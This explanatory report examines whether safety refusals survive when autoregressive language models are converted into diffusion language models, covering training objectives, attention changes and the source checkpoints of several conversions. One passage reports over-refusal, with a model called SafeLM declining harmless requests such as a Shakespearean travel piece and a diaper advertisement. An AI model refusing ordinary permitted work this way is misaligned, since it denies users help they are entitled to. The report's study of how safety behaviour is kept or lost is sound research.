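# Whether safety alignment survives converting autoregressive models into diffusion language models

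## Autoregressive models, diffusion models and safety training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all of the best-known models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time and predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made up entirely of masks or random tokens and fills in many positions at once over several steps, which can make it much faster than an autoregressive model.

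A developer can train a diffusion language model from random weights, but it is cheaper to convert an existing autoregressive model. Conversion retrains the weights of the autoregressive model (the source model) until they generate text by diffusion (the converted model). Many source models have had safety tuning, which uses examples or preferences to teach a model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content. Conversion replaces the objective under which the source model learned that behavior with one that has no term for safety. The refusals may survive the retraining, weaken or disappear, and a developer who adds new safety examples during conversion may never find out which of these happened to the original refusals.

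### Next-token prediction

For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, $x^1$ to $x^L$, an autoregressive model with weights $\theta$ computes the probability of the whole as a product of next-token probabilities, where $x^{<i}$ stands for all tokens before position $i$ (the first token has none):

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ so that real text becomes probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, averaged over the training texts:

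$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over $x$. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. To generate text, the model samples a token from its prediction, appends it and predicts again, without changing the tokens it has already written.

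### Masked diffusion

Masking has become the main approach among open-source diffusion language models, according to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025). In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe how masking works in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch.

Each training example starts with a clean text $x_0$ and a random masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1. The procedure replaces each token, independently of the others, with a special mask token M with probability $t$, and leaves it alone with probability $1-t$. The result is the corrupted text $x_t$. At $t=0$ the text is intact, and at $t=1$ only masks remain. As $t$ rises, a masked token never turns back into a word, so the literature calls the mask an absorbing state. The network takes $x_t$ as input and predicts the original token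 at every masked position. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in S}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ now runs over masking rates, texts and random maskings. The sum covers only $S$, the set of masked positions. Each term contains the probability that the model gives to the original token $x_0^i$, given the corrupted text on both sides of position $i$.

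The weight $1/t$ keeps the total weight about the same at every masking rate. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 masks about 10 tokens that each count tenfold, and a rate of 0.9 masks about 90 that each count about 1.1 times, so the total is about 100 in both cases. *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026), a recipe for converting models with little compute, accordingly describes the factor as a correction for the masking rate. An individual masked token, however, gets more weight when little of the other text is masked, and *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the factor that way. Some papers write the loss more generally, with a weight of $-\alpha_t'/(1-\alpha_t)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the probability that a token is still visible at time $t$ and $\alpha_t'$ is the rate of change of $\alpha_t$. Setting $\alpha_t = 1-t$ gives $1/t$ again.

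Both objectives penalize the model for giving a low probability to the right token, but the model predicts that token from different context. If the masks cover exactly the end of a text, predicting the first masked token is the same task as autoregressive prediction. Almost every other masking requires predictions that the source model was never trained to make, such as guessing the opening of an answer from a few words in its middle.

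An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of an answer. The masked diffusion loss, as Nie and colleagues note, is only an upper bound on the negative log-probability, and estimating it requires averaging over random maskings. This complicates preference training, described below.

Generation reverses the masking. The model receives the prompt followed by a block of masks and predicts all the masked tokens at once. The sampler keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again. In a step from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$, it remasks a share $s/t$ of the predictions on average. With eight positions and four equal steps, the first step goes from $t = 1$ to $s = 0.75$, so the sampler remasks six tokens and keeps two. Each later step keeps two more until no masks remain. In theory the sampler should choose which tokens to remask at random, but in practice it often remasks those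 the model is least confident about. More steps usually give better text but take longer.

Two variants of diffusion matter for conversion. Block diffusion writes blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only inside each block. The other variant corrupts text with random vocabulary tokens instead of masks. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that does both, with blocks of 256 tokens and a plain cross-entropy loss without the $1/t$ weight. Standard masked diffusion keeps a token once the sampler has accepted it, whereas DiffusionGemma can still change any token in the current block. In one example, the researchers asked for the answer to a small arithmetic problem before the reasoning. The autoregressive source model wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also guessed −1 at first, but revised it while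 filling in the reasoning, so the finished text opened with −25.

### Base and instruction-tuned checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. A base checkpoint comes straight from pretraining on a large body of text. It is best at continuing text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning makes a pretrained model more like an assistant. The developer collects prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to produce each response from its prompt. For a diffusion language model, the loss keeps the same form, but only the response is masked. Nie and colleagues used 4.5 million pairs for LLaDA, and Ye and colleagues used 1.8 million for Dream 7B. This stage includes safety training if some of the pairs match a harmful request with a refusal.

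Fine-tuning of this kind shows the model only what to write. Preference training adds examples of what not to write. In direct preference optimization, a common method, each example has a prompt $c$, a preferred response $x_w$ and a rejected response $x_l$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x_w)-\Delta(x_l)]\big)\right],\qquad \Delta(x)=\log p_\theta(x\mid c)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)$$

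The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so $\Delta(x)$ measures how much more probable a response has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred response would be a refusal and the rejected one a helpful answer. Diffusion language models cannot supply the exact log-probabilities in this formula. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced these with estimates of the bound and trained on 1.5 million preference pairs.

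Instruction-tuned checkpoints have usually had safety tuning as well. The labels "base" and "instruction-tuned" do not reliably indicate whether a checkpoint is safe, though some base checkpoints are unsafe as expected. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) found that Falcon3-7B-Base, which has no instruction or safety tuning, does not refuse harmful requests. Its unsafe rate was 0.73, although much of that output was broken continuation rather than real compliance.

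Other base checkpoints refuse many harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 such requests directly to three of them, and the Qwen checkpoint refused 97.5%, the LLaMA checkpoint 47.5% and the Ministral checkpoint 29.5%. Pretraining alone can produce such behavior. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models whose pretraining included safety reflections. Before any fine-tuning, their harmful-response rate on one test was 2.92% or 1.01%, depending on the version, compared with 9.89% for a baseline.

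The label "instruct" does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). Any claim that conversion preserved or destroyed safety therefore requires measuring how safe the source model was.

### What counts as safety

In this report, a safe model declines harmful requests, answers harmless ones, and avoids harmful content that nobody asked for, such as a slur in a reply to an ordinary question. Developers differ on what counts as harmful, but they mostly agree on the core categories. For example, the model card for DiffusionGemma, Google's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, lists child sexual abuse and exploitation, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

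A safety-aligned model must also answer harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfect. Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is a common side effect of safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* gives two examples from an existing model called SafeLM. SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, saying the style was inappropriate, and refused to design a diaper advertisement, saying it would not help with anything about children's products.

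Conversion can also damage fluency. Kuiper and Bagheri had their converted models write 128 tokens in 64 steps and measured perplexity, a score of how improbable the text is under a separate language model. The converted models scored 8.3 to 11.1 and their source models 2.2 to 3.0, where lower is better. A converted model that responds to a harmful request with garbled text has neither helped the user nor refused, so the response should not be counted as evidence of safety.

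### Retention and relearning

Whether a converted model is safe is a separate question from whether the source model's safety survived conversion. Suppose a developer converts a base checkpoint that answers most harmful requests, then fine-tunes the result on harmful requests paired with refusals. The converted model now refuses, but the source model had almost no safety to pass on. This is relearning, in which the safety behavior comes from examples used during or after conversion. Retention is when safety behavior that the source model already had persists through conversion.

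LLaDA2.0 took roughly this route. Bie and colleagues converted two autoregressive base models with continued pretraining, and only then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They describe the released models as optimized for safety through that last stage. A low harmful-response rate in LLaDA2.0 would therefore be weak evidence that conversion preserves safety alignment, although some of the refusals could still come from the base models, given how much certain base checkpoints refuse.

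A conversion can also preserve a model's behavior completely and still produce an unsafe model. For example, a perfect conversion of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would comply with most harmful requests because the original does.

It is unclear whether DiffusionGemma retained Gemma 4's safety behavior or relearned it during conversion. Google DeepMind started from the final, publicly released weights of Gemma 4, after all of that model's post-training, so it had safety training to retain. The conversion then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), with data adapted from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning recipe. Google reports minimal policy violations in tests without safety filters, and few unjustified refusals. These results are evidence about the finished model's safety, but either retention or relearning could have produced them.

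The distinction matters to anyone planning to convert a model using only data such as mathematics and code, because that data would contain no safety examples to restore any safety alignment lost in the conversion. People who only use the finished model can ignore it.

### Why developers convert

The main reason is price. Kuiper and Bagheri compared training budgets using one assumed rental price for computing time. Their dollar figures are illustrative, not actual bills, and the GPU-hours for Dream 7B and DiffuLLaMA, an early conversion, are estimates.

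| Model | Starting weights | Tokens of diffusion training | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | random | 2.3 trillion | 130,000 | $674,830 |
| Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 580 billion, plus fine-tuning | 17,105 | $88,791 |
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | LLaMA | 65 billion | 1,917 | $9,951 |
| BYOD-Llama | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | at most 102.4 million | 3.2 | $11 |

The figures for converted models leave out the training of the source model, which someone else has already paid for.

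Training a diffusion language model from scratch may be more practical than its reputation suggests. A widely cited estimate is that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive one to match its likelihood. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) covers about 1,700 models, using block diffusion and exact likelihoods instead of the likelihood bound, and finds that this figure substantially overstates the gap. Even with no gap, training from scratch would require a full pretraining run, so conversion would still take far less computation for anyone who already has good weights.

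Converted models are already in wide use. Google released DiffusionGemma on June 10, 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026). Its conversion took less than 10% of the source model's training tokens, and by late August its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 1.95 million downloads in a month. Individuals can also convert models. Kuiper and Bagheri converted four instruction-tuned models on a single cloud GPU, in three to four hours each, and scored them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, none of which tests refusal.

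## How an autoregressive model is turned into a diffusion model

Conversion changes very little of the network. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes converting a Qwen-style model by keeping the whole architecture and switching one setting, so that each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones during diffusion training. The developer must also choose a kind of noise, decide which position's output predicts which token, and train the model until it works under the new conditions. Most developers then fine-tune the result on instructions. These choices determine how much the new task differs from the one on which the source model learned to refuse.

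### A five-token refusal under both losses

Suppose the prompt $c$ is a harmful request and the training answer is "I cannot help with that", counting each word as one token. The autoregressive loss has five terms, each with a slightly longer context than the last:

$$\begin{aligned}
&-\log p(\text{I}\mid c)\\
&-\log p(\text{cannot}\mid c,\ \text{I})\\
&-\log p(\text{help}\mid c,\ \text{I cannot})\\
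&-\log p(\text{with}\mid c,\ \text{I cannot help})\\
&-\log p(\text{that}\mid c,\ \text{I cannot help with})
\end{aligned}$$

For masked diffusion, suppose the random masking rate is $t=0.6$ and the masks happen to fall on positions 1, 2 and 4. The corrupted answer $x_t$ is then "M M help M that", and the loss has three terms:

$$-\frac{1}{0.6}\Big[\log p(\text{I}\mid c,x_t)+\log p(\text{cannot}\mid c,x_t)+\log p(\text{with}\mid c,x_t)\Big]$$

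All three predictions use the same context: the prompt, "help" and "that". The source model always had "I" in its context when it predicted "cannot", but here the model has to predict "cannot" without "I" and with two later words. Those two words fit "I can help with that" just as well, so the model can only use the prompt to determine whether position 2 should hold a refusal or an offer of help. If the model gives "I" and "with" a probability of 0.9 each and "cannot" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 1.5, and "cannot" accounts for about three quarters of it. The words "help" and "that" add nothing to the loss because they are not masked this time.

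### Opening the attention mask

In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each position gathers information from other positions through attention. The network computes a query vector $q_i$ for the position that is gathering and a key vector $k_j$ for each position it might gather from. With vectors of length $d$, the attention score in an autoregressive model is

$$s_{ij}=\begin{cases} q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} & \text{if } j\le i\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>i\end{cases}$$

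Causal attention sets the score for every later token to $-\infty$, which becomes an attention weight of zero, so no position receives information from later tokens. Removing this rule gives bidirectional attention. The model's parameters stay the same, but its internal states change at every position. Later tokens now contribute directly to every position except the last, which changes from the second layer on because it attends to earlier positions that have already changed.

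Ye and colleagues converted a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Its loss was high at the start, which they attributed to the change in attention, but it stayed below that of a model trained from scratch throughout 200 billion tokens of training.

Some autoregressive models are much harder to convert than others. In *TESS 2*, Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained several base models with the same recipe on about 2 billion tokens each. Mistral reached a perplexity of 24.3, but Llama 3 reached 880 and Llama 2 reached 3,619, both far worse than a network that started from random weights (54.4). They suspect that bidirectional attention changed Llama's internal states too much, and that Mistral may have been pretrained with a partly bidirectional objective. But Llama also trained worse than Mistral in a pilot run that kept causal attention, so the attention change is probably not the whole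 explanation. Llama was also far from fully trained, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

Developers have tried to make the switch from causal to bidirectional attention more gradual. In *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did this for DiffuGPT, their conversions of small GPT-2 models. Training starts with causal attention and lets each token attend to a growing random share of the later positions, until it can attend to all of them. Their 7-billion-parameter model, DiffuLLaMA, switched directly to bidirectional attention, although Bie and colleagues list it among the models with a gradual transition. When Gong and colleagues ran ablation tests, leaving out one part of the recipe at a time, the gradual transition made a difference of only about 2 points.

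Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Next-Token to Next-Block*, argue that this transition is unnatural because an early token that can attend to a random handful of later tokens gets incomplete and possibly misleading context. The objection seems weaker for ordinary masked diffusion, where the masks hide a random subset of later tokens anyway. Their results are also mixed. Averaged over four mathematics and coding benchmarks, random opening scored higher than an immediate switch for Qwen3-4B (47.6 against 46.2), but lower for Qwen3-8B (48.8 against 50.9) and openPangu-7B (44.3 against 49.0). They ran this comparison on block diffusion, so it does not directly test what Gong and colleagues did.

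### Keeping left-to-right order between blocks

Tian and colleagues prefer to make block diffusion the goal of the conversion. Next-token prediction is the same as block diffusion with blocks of one token, so they start there and double the block size at fixed intervals until it reaches 32. If $s$ is the training step, $s_0$ the length of an optional warm-up and $\Delta$ the interval between doublings, the block size is

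$$b(s)=\min\left\{32,\ 2^{\lfloor \max(0,\,s-s_0)/\Delta\rfloor}\right\}$$

To train on all blocks at once, they give the network a corrupted copy of the text and a clean copy side by side. Each corrupted block can attend to itself and to the clean version of the blocks before it, as it will during generation. Their full method, which also adds a loss described below, had the best average for all three source models (50.3, 53.3 and 54.9). However, both Qwen models did better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, with an immediate switch.

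Developers must also choose how finished text attends to itself. Many block diffusion models use bidirectional attention inside finished blocks as well as the current one. Tian and colleagues compared this with strictly causal attention in the prompt and all finished blocks. After 2,000 training steps, the causal version scored 68.8 against the bidirectional version's 60.1 on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 36.8 against 1.6 on the harder MATH benchmark. The score of 1.6 suggests that something in the bidirectional version had barely begun to work, so the size of the gap may reflect early training more than how finished models would compare.

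*PreDiff-LM* (2026) reports a similar benefit without blocks. Perplexity fell from 34.1 to 28.7 in a matched comparison when the model used causal attention on the prompt and bidirectional attention on the answer. Such designs could matter for safety because, if prompt tokens attend only to earlier prompt tokens, the network starts the conversion with exactly the internal states that the source model computed from a harmful request. Full bidirectional attention changes those states before any training.

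Bie and colleagues warn that switching objectives directly often makes training unstable and severely damages pretrained knowledge. For LLaDA2.0, they therefore raised the block size from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, at which point the whole sequence is one block. They did most of the training at that size, then reduced the block size to around 32. Small blocks make generation faster because the model can store its computations for finished text instead of repeating them at every step. *Efficient-DLM* likewise aims to keep the source model's left-to-right knowledge while filling in small chunks of text.

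A converted model can also keep causal attention everywhere. In *From AR to Diffusion*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) train a model to fill in up to 16 masked tokens at once while each prediction still depends only on the tokens before it. A small additional network estimates how many tokens to attempt. The sampler always accepts the next token but accepts later ones only if the model is confident enough, so in difficult passages the model goes back to generating one token at a time. With causal attention, however, an early word cannot depend on a later one, and Tae and colleagues regard that dependence as a core benefit of diffusion.

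The table shows the words available for each masked token of the refusal. In the last column, "I cannot help" is one block and "with that" starts the next.

| Token to predict | Source model | Diffusion, bidirectional attention | Diffusion, causal attention | Diffusion in blocks of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | prompt | prompt, "help", "that" | prompt | prompt, "help" |
| cannot | prompt, "I" | prompt, "help", "that" | prompt | prompt, "help" |
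| with | prompt, "I cannot help" | prompt, "help", "that" | prompt, "help" | prompt, "I cannot help", "that" |

When generating with these blocks, the model writes "I cannot help" before any of the text that follows it. A fully bidirectional model can fill in later words first, including words that fit a helpful answer better than a refusal.

### Choosing the noise

Most conversions use masks, which mark exactly the positions the model must predict. During training, every visible token is correct. The mask needs its own token, and Kuiper and Bagheri reused one already in each model's vocabulary, so they did not have to add one.

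With random-token noise, the refusal might become "river cannot help seven that". Nothing marks "river" and "seven" as wrong, so the model has to check every word, including the correct ones. But it also learns to repair text that already looks complete, which allows DiffusionGemma to revise its earlier guesses. Kuiper and Bagheri chose masks for their simplicity.

Tae and colleagues used continuous noise instead. They represent each token as a long vector with one entry per vocabulary word, which is $+5$ for the correct word and $-5$ for all the others. Writing $S_0$ for the clean vectors of the whole text, the corrupted version is

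$$S_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,S_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. The network turns each noisy vector into a weighted average of word embeddings, which are the vectors it uses to represent words. A half-finished answer is therefore a blend of possible words at every position, and "can" and "cannot" could both be partly present in the same place. The loss is still the ordinary cross-entropy on the correct word.

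### Keeping or dropping the label shift

In an autoregressive model, the output at one position predicts the token at the next. Diffusion models normally predict a masked token from the output at the mask's own position. Let $h_i$ be the final internal state at position $i$ and $W$ the output layer. The two conventions for predicting the token at position $i$ are

$$\text{shifted: } \operatorname{softmax}(W h_{i-1})\qquad\qquad \text{unshifted: } \operatorname{softmax}(W h_i)$$

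In "M M help M that", where M is a mask, the shifted version predicts "with" from the output at "help", as the source model did. It predicts "I" from the output at the last token of the prompt. The unshifted version predicts "with" from the output at the mask in position 4, which the source model used to predict the fifth word.

Ye and colleagues kept the shift in Dream 7B to preserve the positional relationship the source model had learned. Tae and colleagues found that the shift made training converge faster. In ablation tests by Gong and colleagues, omitting the shift worsened results by 12 to 15 points, several times the effect of opening the attention mask gradually.

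A conversion can work without the shift. Kuiper and Bagheri dropped it, and all four of their models still learned to generate text from a fully masked answer. They did not train a shifted version for comparison, so their results do not show whether the shift would have helped.

### Continued training and the learning rate

The model is then trained on the new task, usually with far more data than instruction tuning uses. Tae and colleagues skipped this stage in one test, going straight from the Mistral base model to instruction tuning with diffusion. The resulting model scored 3.6 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 85.4 for the full recipe. On AlpacaEval, which scores answers to general requests, it scored 0, compared with 63.1.

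The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Ye and colleagues report that too high a rate quickly degrades the left-to-right knowledge in the source model's weights, which removes much of the benefit of starting from them. If the rate is too low, the model may struggle to learn diffusion. They give no figures for where either problem begins. Tae and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Kuiper and Bagheri all used a peak rate of $10^{-5}$, but their recipes differed, so this rate will not necessarily suit other conversions. Bie and colleagues describe a similar problem in RND1, a 30-billion-parameter conversion that needed limits on updates to certain layers to avoid losing knowledge.

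If refusals depend on the same weights, a high learning rate could damage them too. Ye and colleagues' finding does not show whether refusals are more or less fragile than general language knowledge. They might be more fragile because safety tuning is usually a short final stage, or less fragile because a refusal is short and highly predictable.

Tian and colleagues tried to limit the drift by continuing to train next-token prediction alongside diffusion:

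$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$$

The additional term is computed on the clean copy of the text, so it adds almost no computation. For openPangu-7B, it raised the benchmark average from 49.0 to 53.0, and gradual block growth raised the average further to 54.9. However, the term rewards the model for predicting the training text, not for behaving like the source model. If that text contains no refusals, the term never rewards refusing, though it may indirectly help preserve the model's existing refusals by keeping the weights closer to where they started.

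Ma and colleagues instead trained on answers that the source model wrote to prompts from public instruction datasets. If some of those prompts are harmful and the source model declines them, its refusals become training examples. The converted model might then behave much like the source model, but this would count as relearning from the conversion data.

The training data can also damage a model's abilities even without diffusion. Tae and colleagues trained an ordinary autoregressive Mistral on the same number of tokens as their diffusion model, then gave it the same instruction tuning. It scored 20.5 on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and 40.7 on GSM8K, while a Mistral given only the instruction tuning scored 50.4 and 52.5. Their diffusion model scored 49.3 on TriviaQA. A developer who finds fewer refusals after conversion would therefore need a similar control before attributing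 the drop to diffusion.

### Fine-tuning on instructions

Random masking makes instruction tuning less efficient for a converted model than for an autoregressive one, because each example trains the model to predict only the answer tokens that happen to be masked. In a refusal, the masks can miss the most important word, such as "cannot". The input then already shows that the answer is a refusal, and the model is trained only to predict the words around it.

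Bie and colleagues address this with complementary masking, which trains on two copies of each example, each masking the tokens that the other leaves visible. If one copy is "M M help M that", the other is "I cannot M with M", so the model learns to predict every token. This should help the model learn more from a small set of safety examples, although they introduced it to speed up training in general.

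A diffusion model often fills an answer block of fixed length, so a short refusal leaves many positions that should contain only end-of-text tokens. If the loss were averaged over all positions together, this padding would dominate it. Kuiper and Bagheri average the loss over answer positions and padding positions separately, then weight the averages 0.9 and 0.1, so a five-token refusal followed by 100 padding tokens still carries 90% of the weight.

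### BYOD, a conversion with frozen weights

Kuiper and Bagheri's BYOD, from October 2026, combines several of these choices. They used the same method to convert the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. They made attention bidirectional in every layer, including over the prompt, used mask noise, and dropped the label shift.

They also froze every original weight. All the learning takes place in adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen ones. For a frozen matrix $W$, the converted model uses

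$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Kuiper and Bagheri set both $r$ and $\alpha$ to 1,024, which is high for adapters, and attached them to the parts of each attention layer that compute queries and values. The adapters made up 4.1% to 5.8% of each final model's parameters. Removing them and restoring causal attention returns the original model exactly, so the conversion cannot overwrite its safety training. It can still change how that training affects the output, since the frozen weights now receive different inputs and work together with new ones.

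Kuiper and Bagheri trained each model for 25,000 updates of 16 examples. No example exceeded 256 tokens, so each model processed at most 102.4 million tokens. The data was 45% general instructions, 18% multiple-choice questions, 18% mathematics and 19% code. They did not use a separate pretraining stage like the one Tae and colleagues found essential. Kuiper and Bagheri started from instruction-tuned models and used masks, whereas Tae and colleagues started from a base model and used continuous noise. These differences may affect whether the extra stage is needed, but no experiment tests them separately.

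Kuiper and Bagheri then ran each converted model and its source model on the same 125 questions from each of nine benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy before and after conversion and groups the benchmarks by type of task.

| Source model | All nine benchmarks | Five multiple-choice benchmarks | Four mathematics and code benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | .657 to .506 | .592 to .598 | .738 to .390 |
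| Qwen2.5 7B | .716 to .490 | .618 to .542 | .839 to .424 |
| Ministral 8B | .644 to .499 | .538 to .562 | .777 to .420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .588 to .487 | .534 to .546 | .654 to .414 |

BYOD came close to LLaDA, a much more expensive diffusion model trained from scratch, which averaged .519 on the same questions. Doubling the training of the Llama version raised its average only from .487 to .492.

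In Kuiper and Bagheri's figures, nearly all of the accuracy loss is in mathematics and code, which require longer answers. Three of the four converted models did slightly better than their source models on multiple-choice questions. This may not reflect retained knowledge, because the conversion data included the training questions of two of those benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. As with refusals, a good score after conversion can come from the source model or from the conversion data.

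Some of the errors in code come from words that do not fit together. After the longer training run, 28% of the Llama version's programs on HumanEval were not valid Python, while all of the source model's programs were valid. One of the invalid programs began with "defdef" instead of "def". Such errors are consistent with the weakness in the refusal example, where the model predicts several masked tokens at once, each independently of the others, but Kuiper and Bagheri did not establish that this was the cause.

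They also checked whether the models used later words. Each model had to fill in a masked word by copying a word from later in the answer. Adding the later word changed the prediction every time in all four models, which would be impossible under causal attention. The Gemma and Ministral versions copied it correctly every time, the Llama version 90% of the time, and the Qwen version only 20%. Qwen was the strongest source model on the benchmarks, so a capable source model does not guarantee a good conversion.

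Kuiper and Bagheri did not measure safety. They warn that converted models inherit unsafe behavior from their source models and training data, but they did not test whether the models also inherit refusals. Their design would suit such a test because each converted model can be compared with its unchanged source model. Anyone running the test would first have to search the general-instruction data for refusals, since the models could have learned to refuse from those examples.

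## Which source models had safety training, and what the converted models were taught afterwards

BYOD started from instruction-tuned models, so the conversion could preserve or lose their refusals. Most of the larger conversions, including DiffuLLaMA and Dream 7B, started from base checkpoints. These two are easy to mistake for conversions of safety-tuned assistants because their source model families, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also have chat versions. Several converted models were later trained on instruction data that may have contained refusals.

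### The sources of DiffuLLaMA and Dream 7B

Gong and colleagues made DiffuLLaMA by continuing the pretraining of a checkpoint they call LLAMA-2-7-HF. The model's Hugging Face page, HKUNLP's *diffullama*, lists the source as Llama-2-7b-hf, which is Meta's pretrained model. Meta tuned a separate checkpoint, with "chat" in its name, for conversation and safety.

Gong and colleagues used ordinary pretraining text for the conversion. They sampled 65 billion tokens, 70% from a general collection called SlimPajama and 30% from a code collection called Starcoder, and trained all of the model's weights. They left instruction tuning for future work. Adding worked solutions to the examples in a prompt usually helps a model with mathematics, but it lowered DiffuLLaMA's score on questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, from 23.6 to 9.5. They thought the lack of instruction tuning was the likely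 reason.

The Llama 2 model that DiffuLLaMA was converted from had no safety tuning, and Gong and colleagues added none. Even if DiffuLLaMA answered every harmful request, that would not be evidence that conversion destroys safety alignment. Llama 2 may have picked up a weak tendency to refuse from its pretraining text, but DiffuLLaMA could have lost it during conversion, as it lost much of Llama 2's knowledge. DiffuLLaMA scored 18.5 on the factual questions in TriviaQA, compared with 45.4 for Llama 2, and Gong and colleagues suspect that they trained on too little data to preserve the source model's knowledge.

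The evidence that Dream 7B came from a base checkpoint is strong but less direct. Ye and colleagues say the source weights were pretrained and call the model Qwen2.5 7B, but they do not call it a base model. *Introducing Dream 7B*, the announcement post by Ye, Xie and colleagues, uses the same name. The Qwen team uses "Qwen2.5-7B" for its base version, lists pretraining as that version's only training stage, and recommends against using it for conversation.

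Ye and colleagues use the name "Qwen2.5 7B" loosely, so the name alone doesn't show whether Dream was converted from the base or the instruction-tuned version. In their comparison of instruction-tuned models, it refers to a version that had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other details suggest that Dream came from the base version. Ye and colleagues released a Dream-Base model without instruction tuning and compared it with other base models. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which studies both Dream and a later conversion called Fast-dLLM v2, traces both to Qwen2.5-7B but specifies the instruction-tuned version only for Fast-dLLM v2.

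Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the wrong baseline for Dream-Instruct because it was almost certainly not Dream's source. The two models share a base checkpoint but had different instruction tuning. By Ye and colleagues' count, Qwen's version used about 1 million pairs for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 for reinforcement learning, whereas Dream-Instruct used 1.8 million pairs for supervised fine-tuning and had no preference stage. If Dream-Instruct refuses fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cause could be the conversion, the different tuning data or the missing preference stage.

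### Sources of the other conversions

The model names in *SDAR* are also easy to misread. In the Qwen3 family, the plain name "Qwen3-8B" refers to the post-trained model and the base model has "Base" in its name, unlike in Qwen2.5, where the plain name refers to the base model. However, Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2025) state in *SDAR* that they started from the base versions of all four Qwen3 models they converted, including the 8-billion-parameter one. They trained each on 50 billion tokens of web text, science and code to turn it into a block diffusion model, then on 4 billion tokens of instruction data.

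LLaDA2.0 also began with base models. Fast-dLLM v2 and DiffusionGemma are the two well-known conversions that started from instruction-tuned checkpoints. In *Fast-dLLM v2*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters into block diffusion models, and they report training on about 1 billion tokens.

That figure is approximate and fits the larger model better. According to an online summary of the paper, *FAST DLLMV2 EfficientBlock DiffusionLLM*, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 1.31 billion tokens, and the smaller one on about 3.15 billion at twice the learning rate. If the smaller model refused less often, the cause could be its size, the additional training or the higher learning rate.

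| Converted model | Source checkpoint | Source type | Conversion training | Later tuning | Known safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | Llama-2-7b-hf | base | 65 billion tokens | none | none |
| Dream 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | almost certainly base | 580 billion tokens | 1.8 million instruction pairs, for Dream-Instruct only | possibly some from Tulu 3, amount unknown |
| SDAR 8B | Qwen3-8B, base version | base | 50 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens of instruction data | none specified |
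| LLaDA2.0 | two autoregressive base models | base | continued pretraining | supervised fine-tuning, then 1.5 million preference pairs | developers cite safety as a goal of the last stage |
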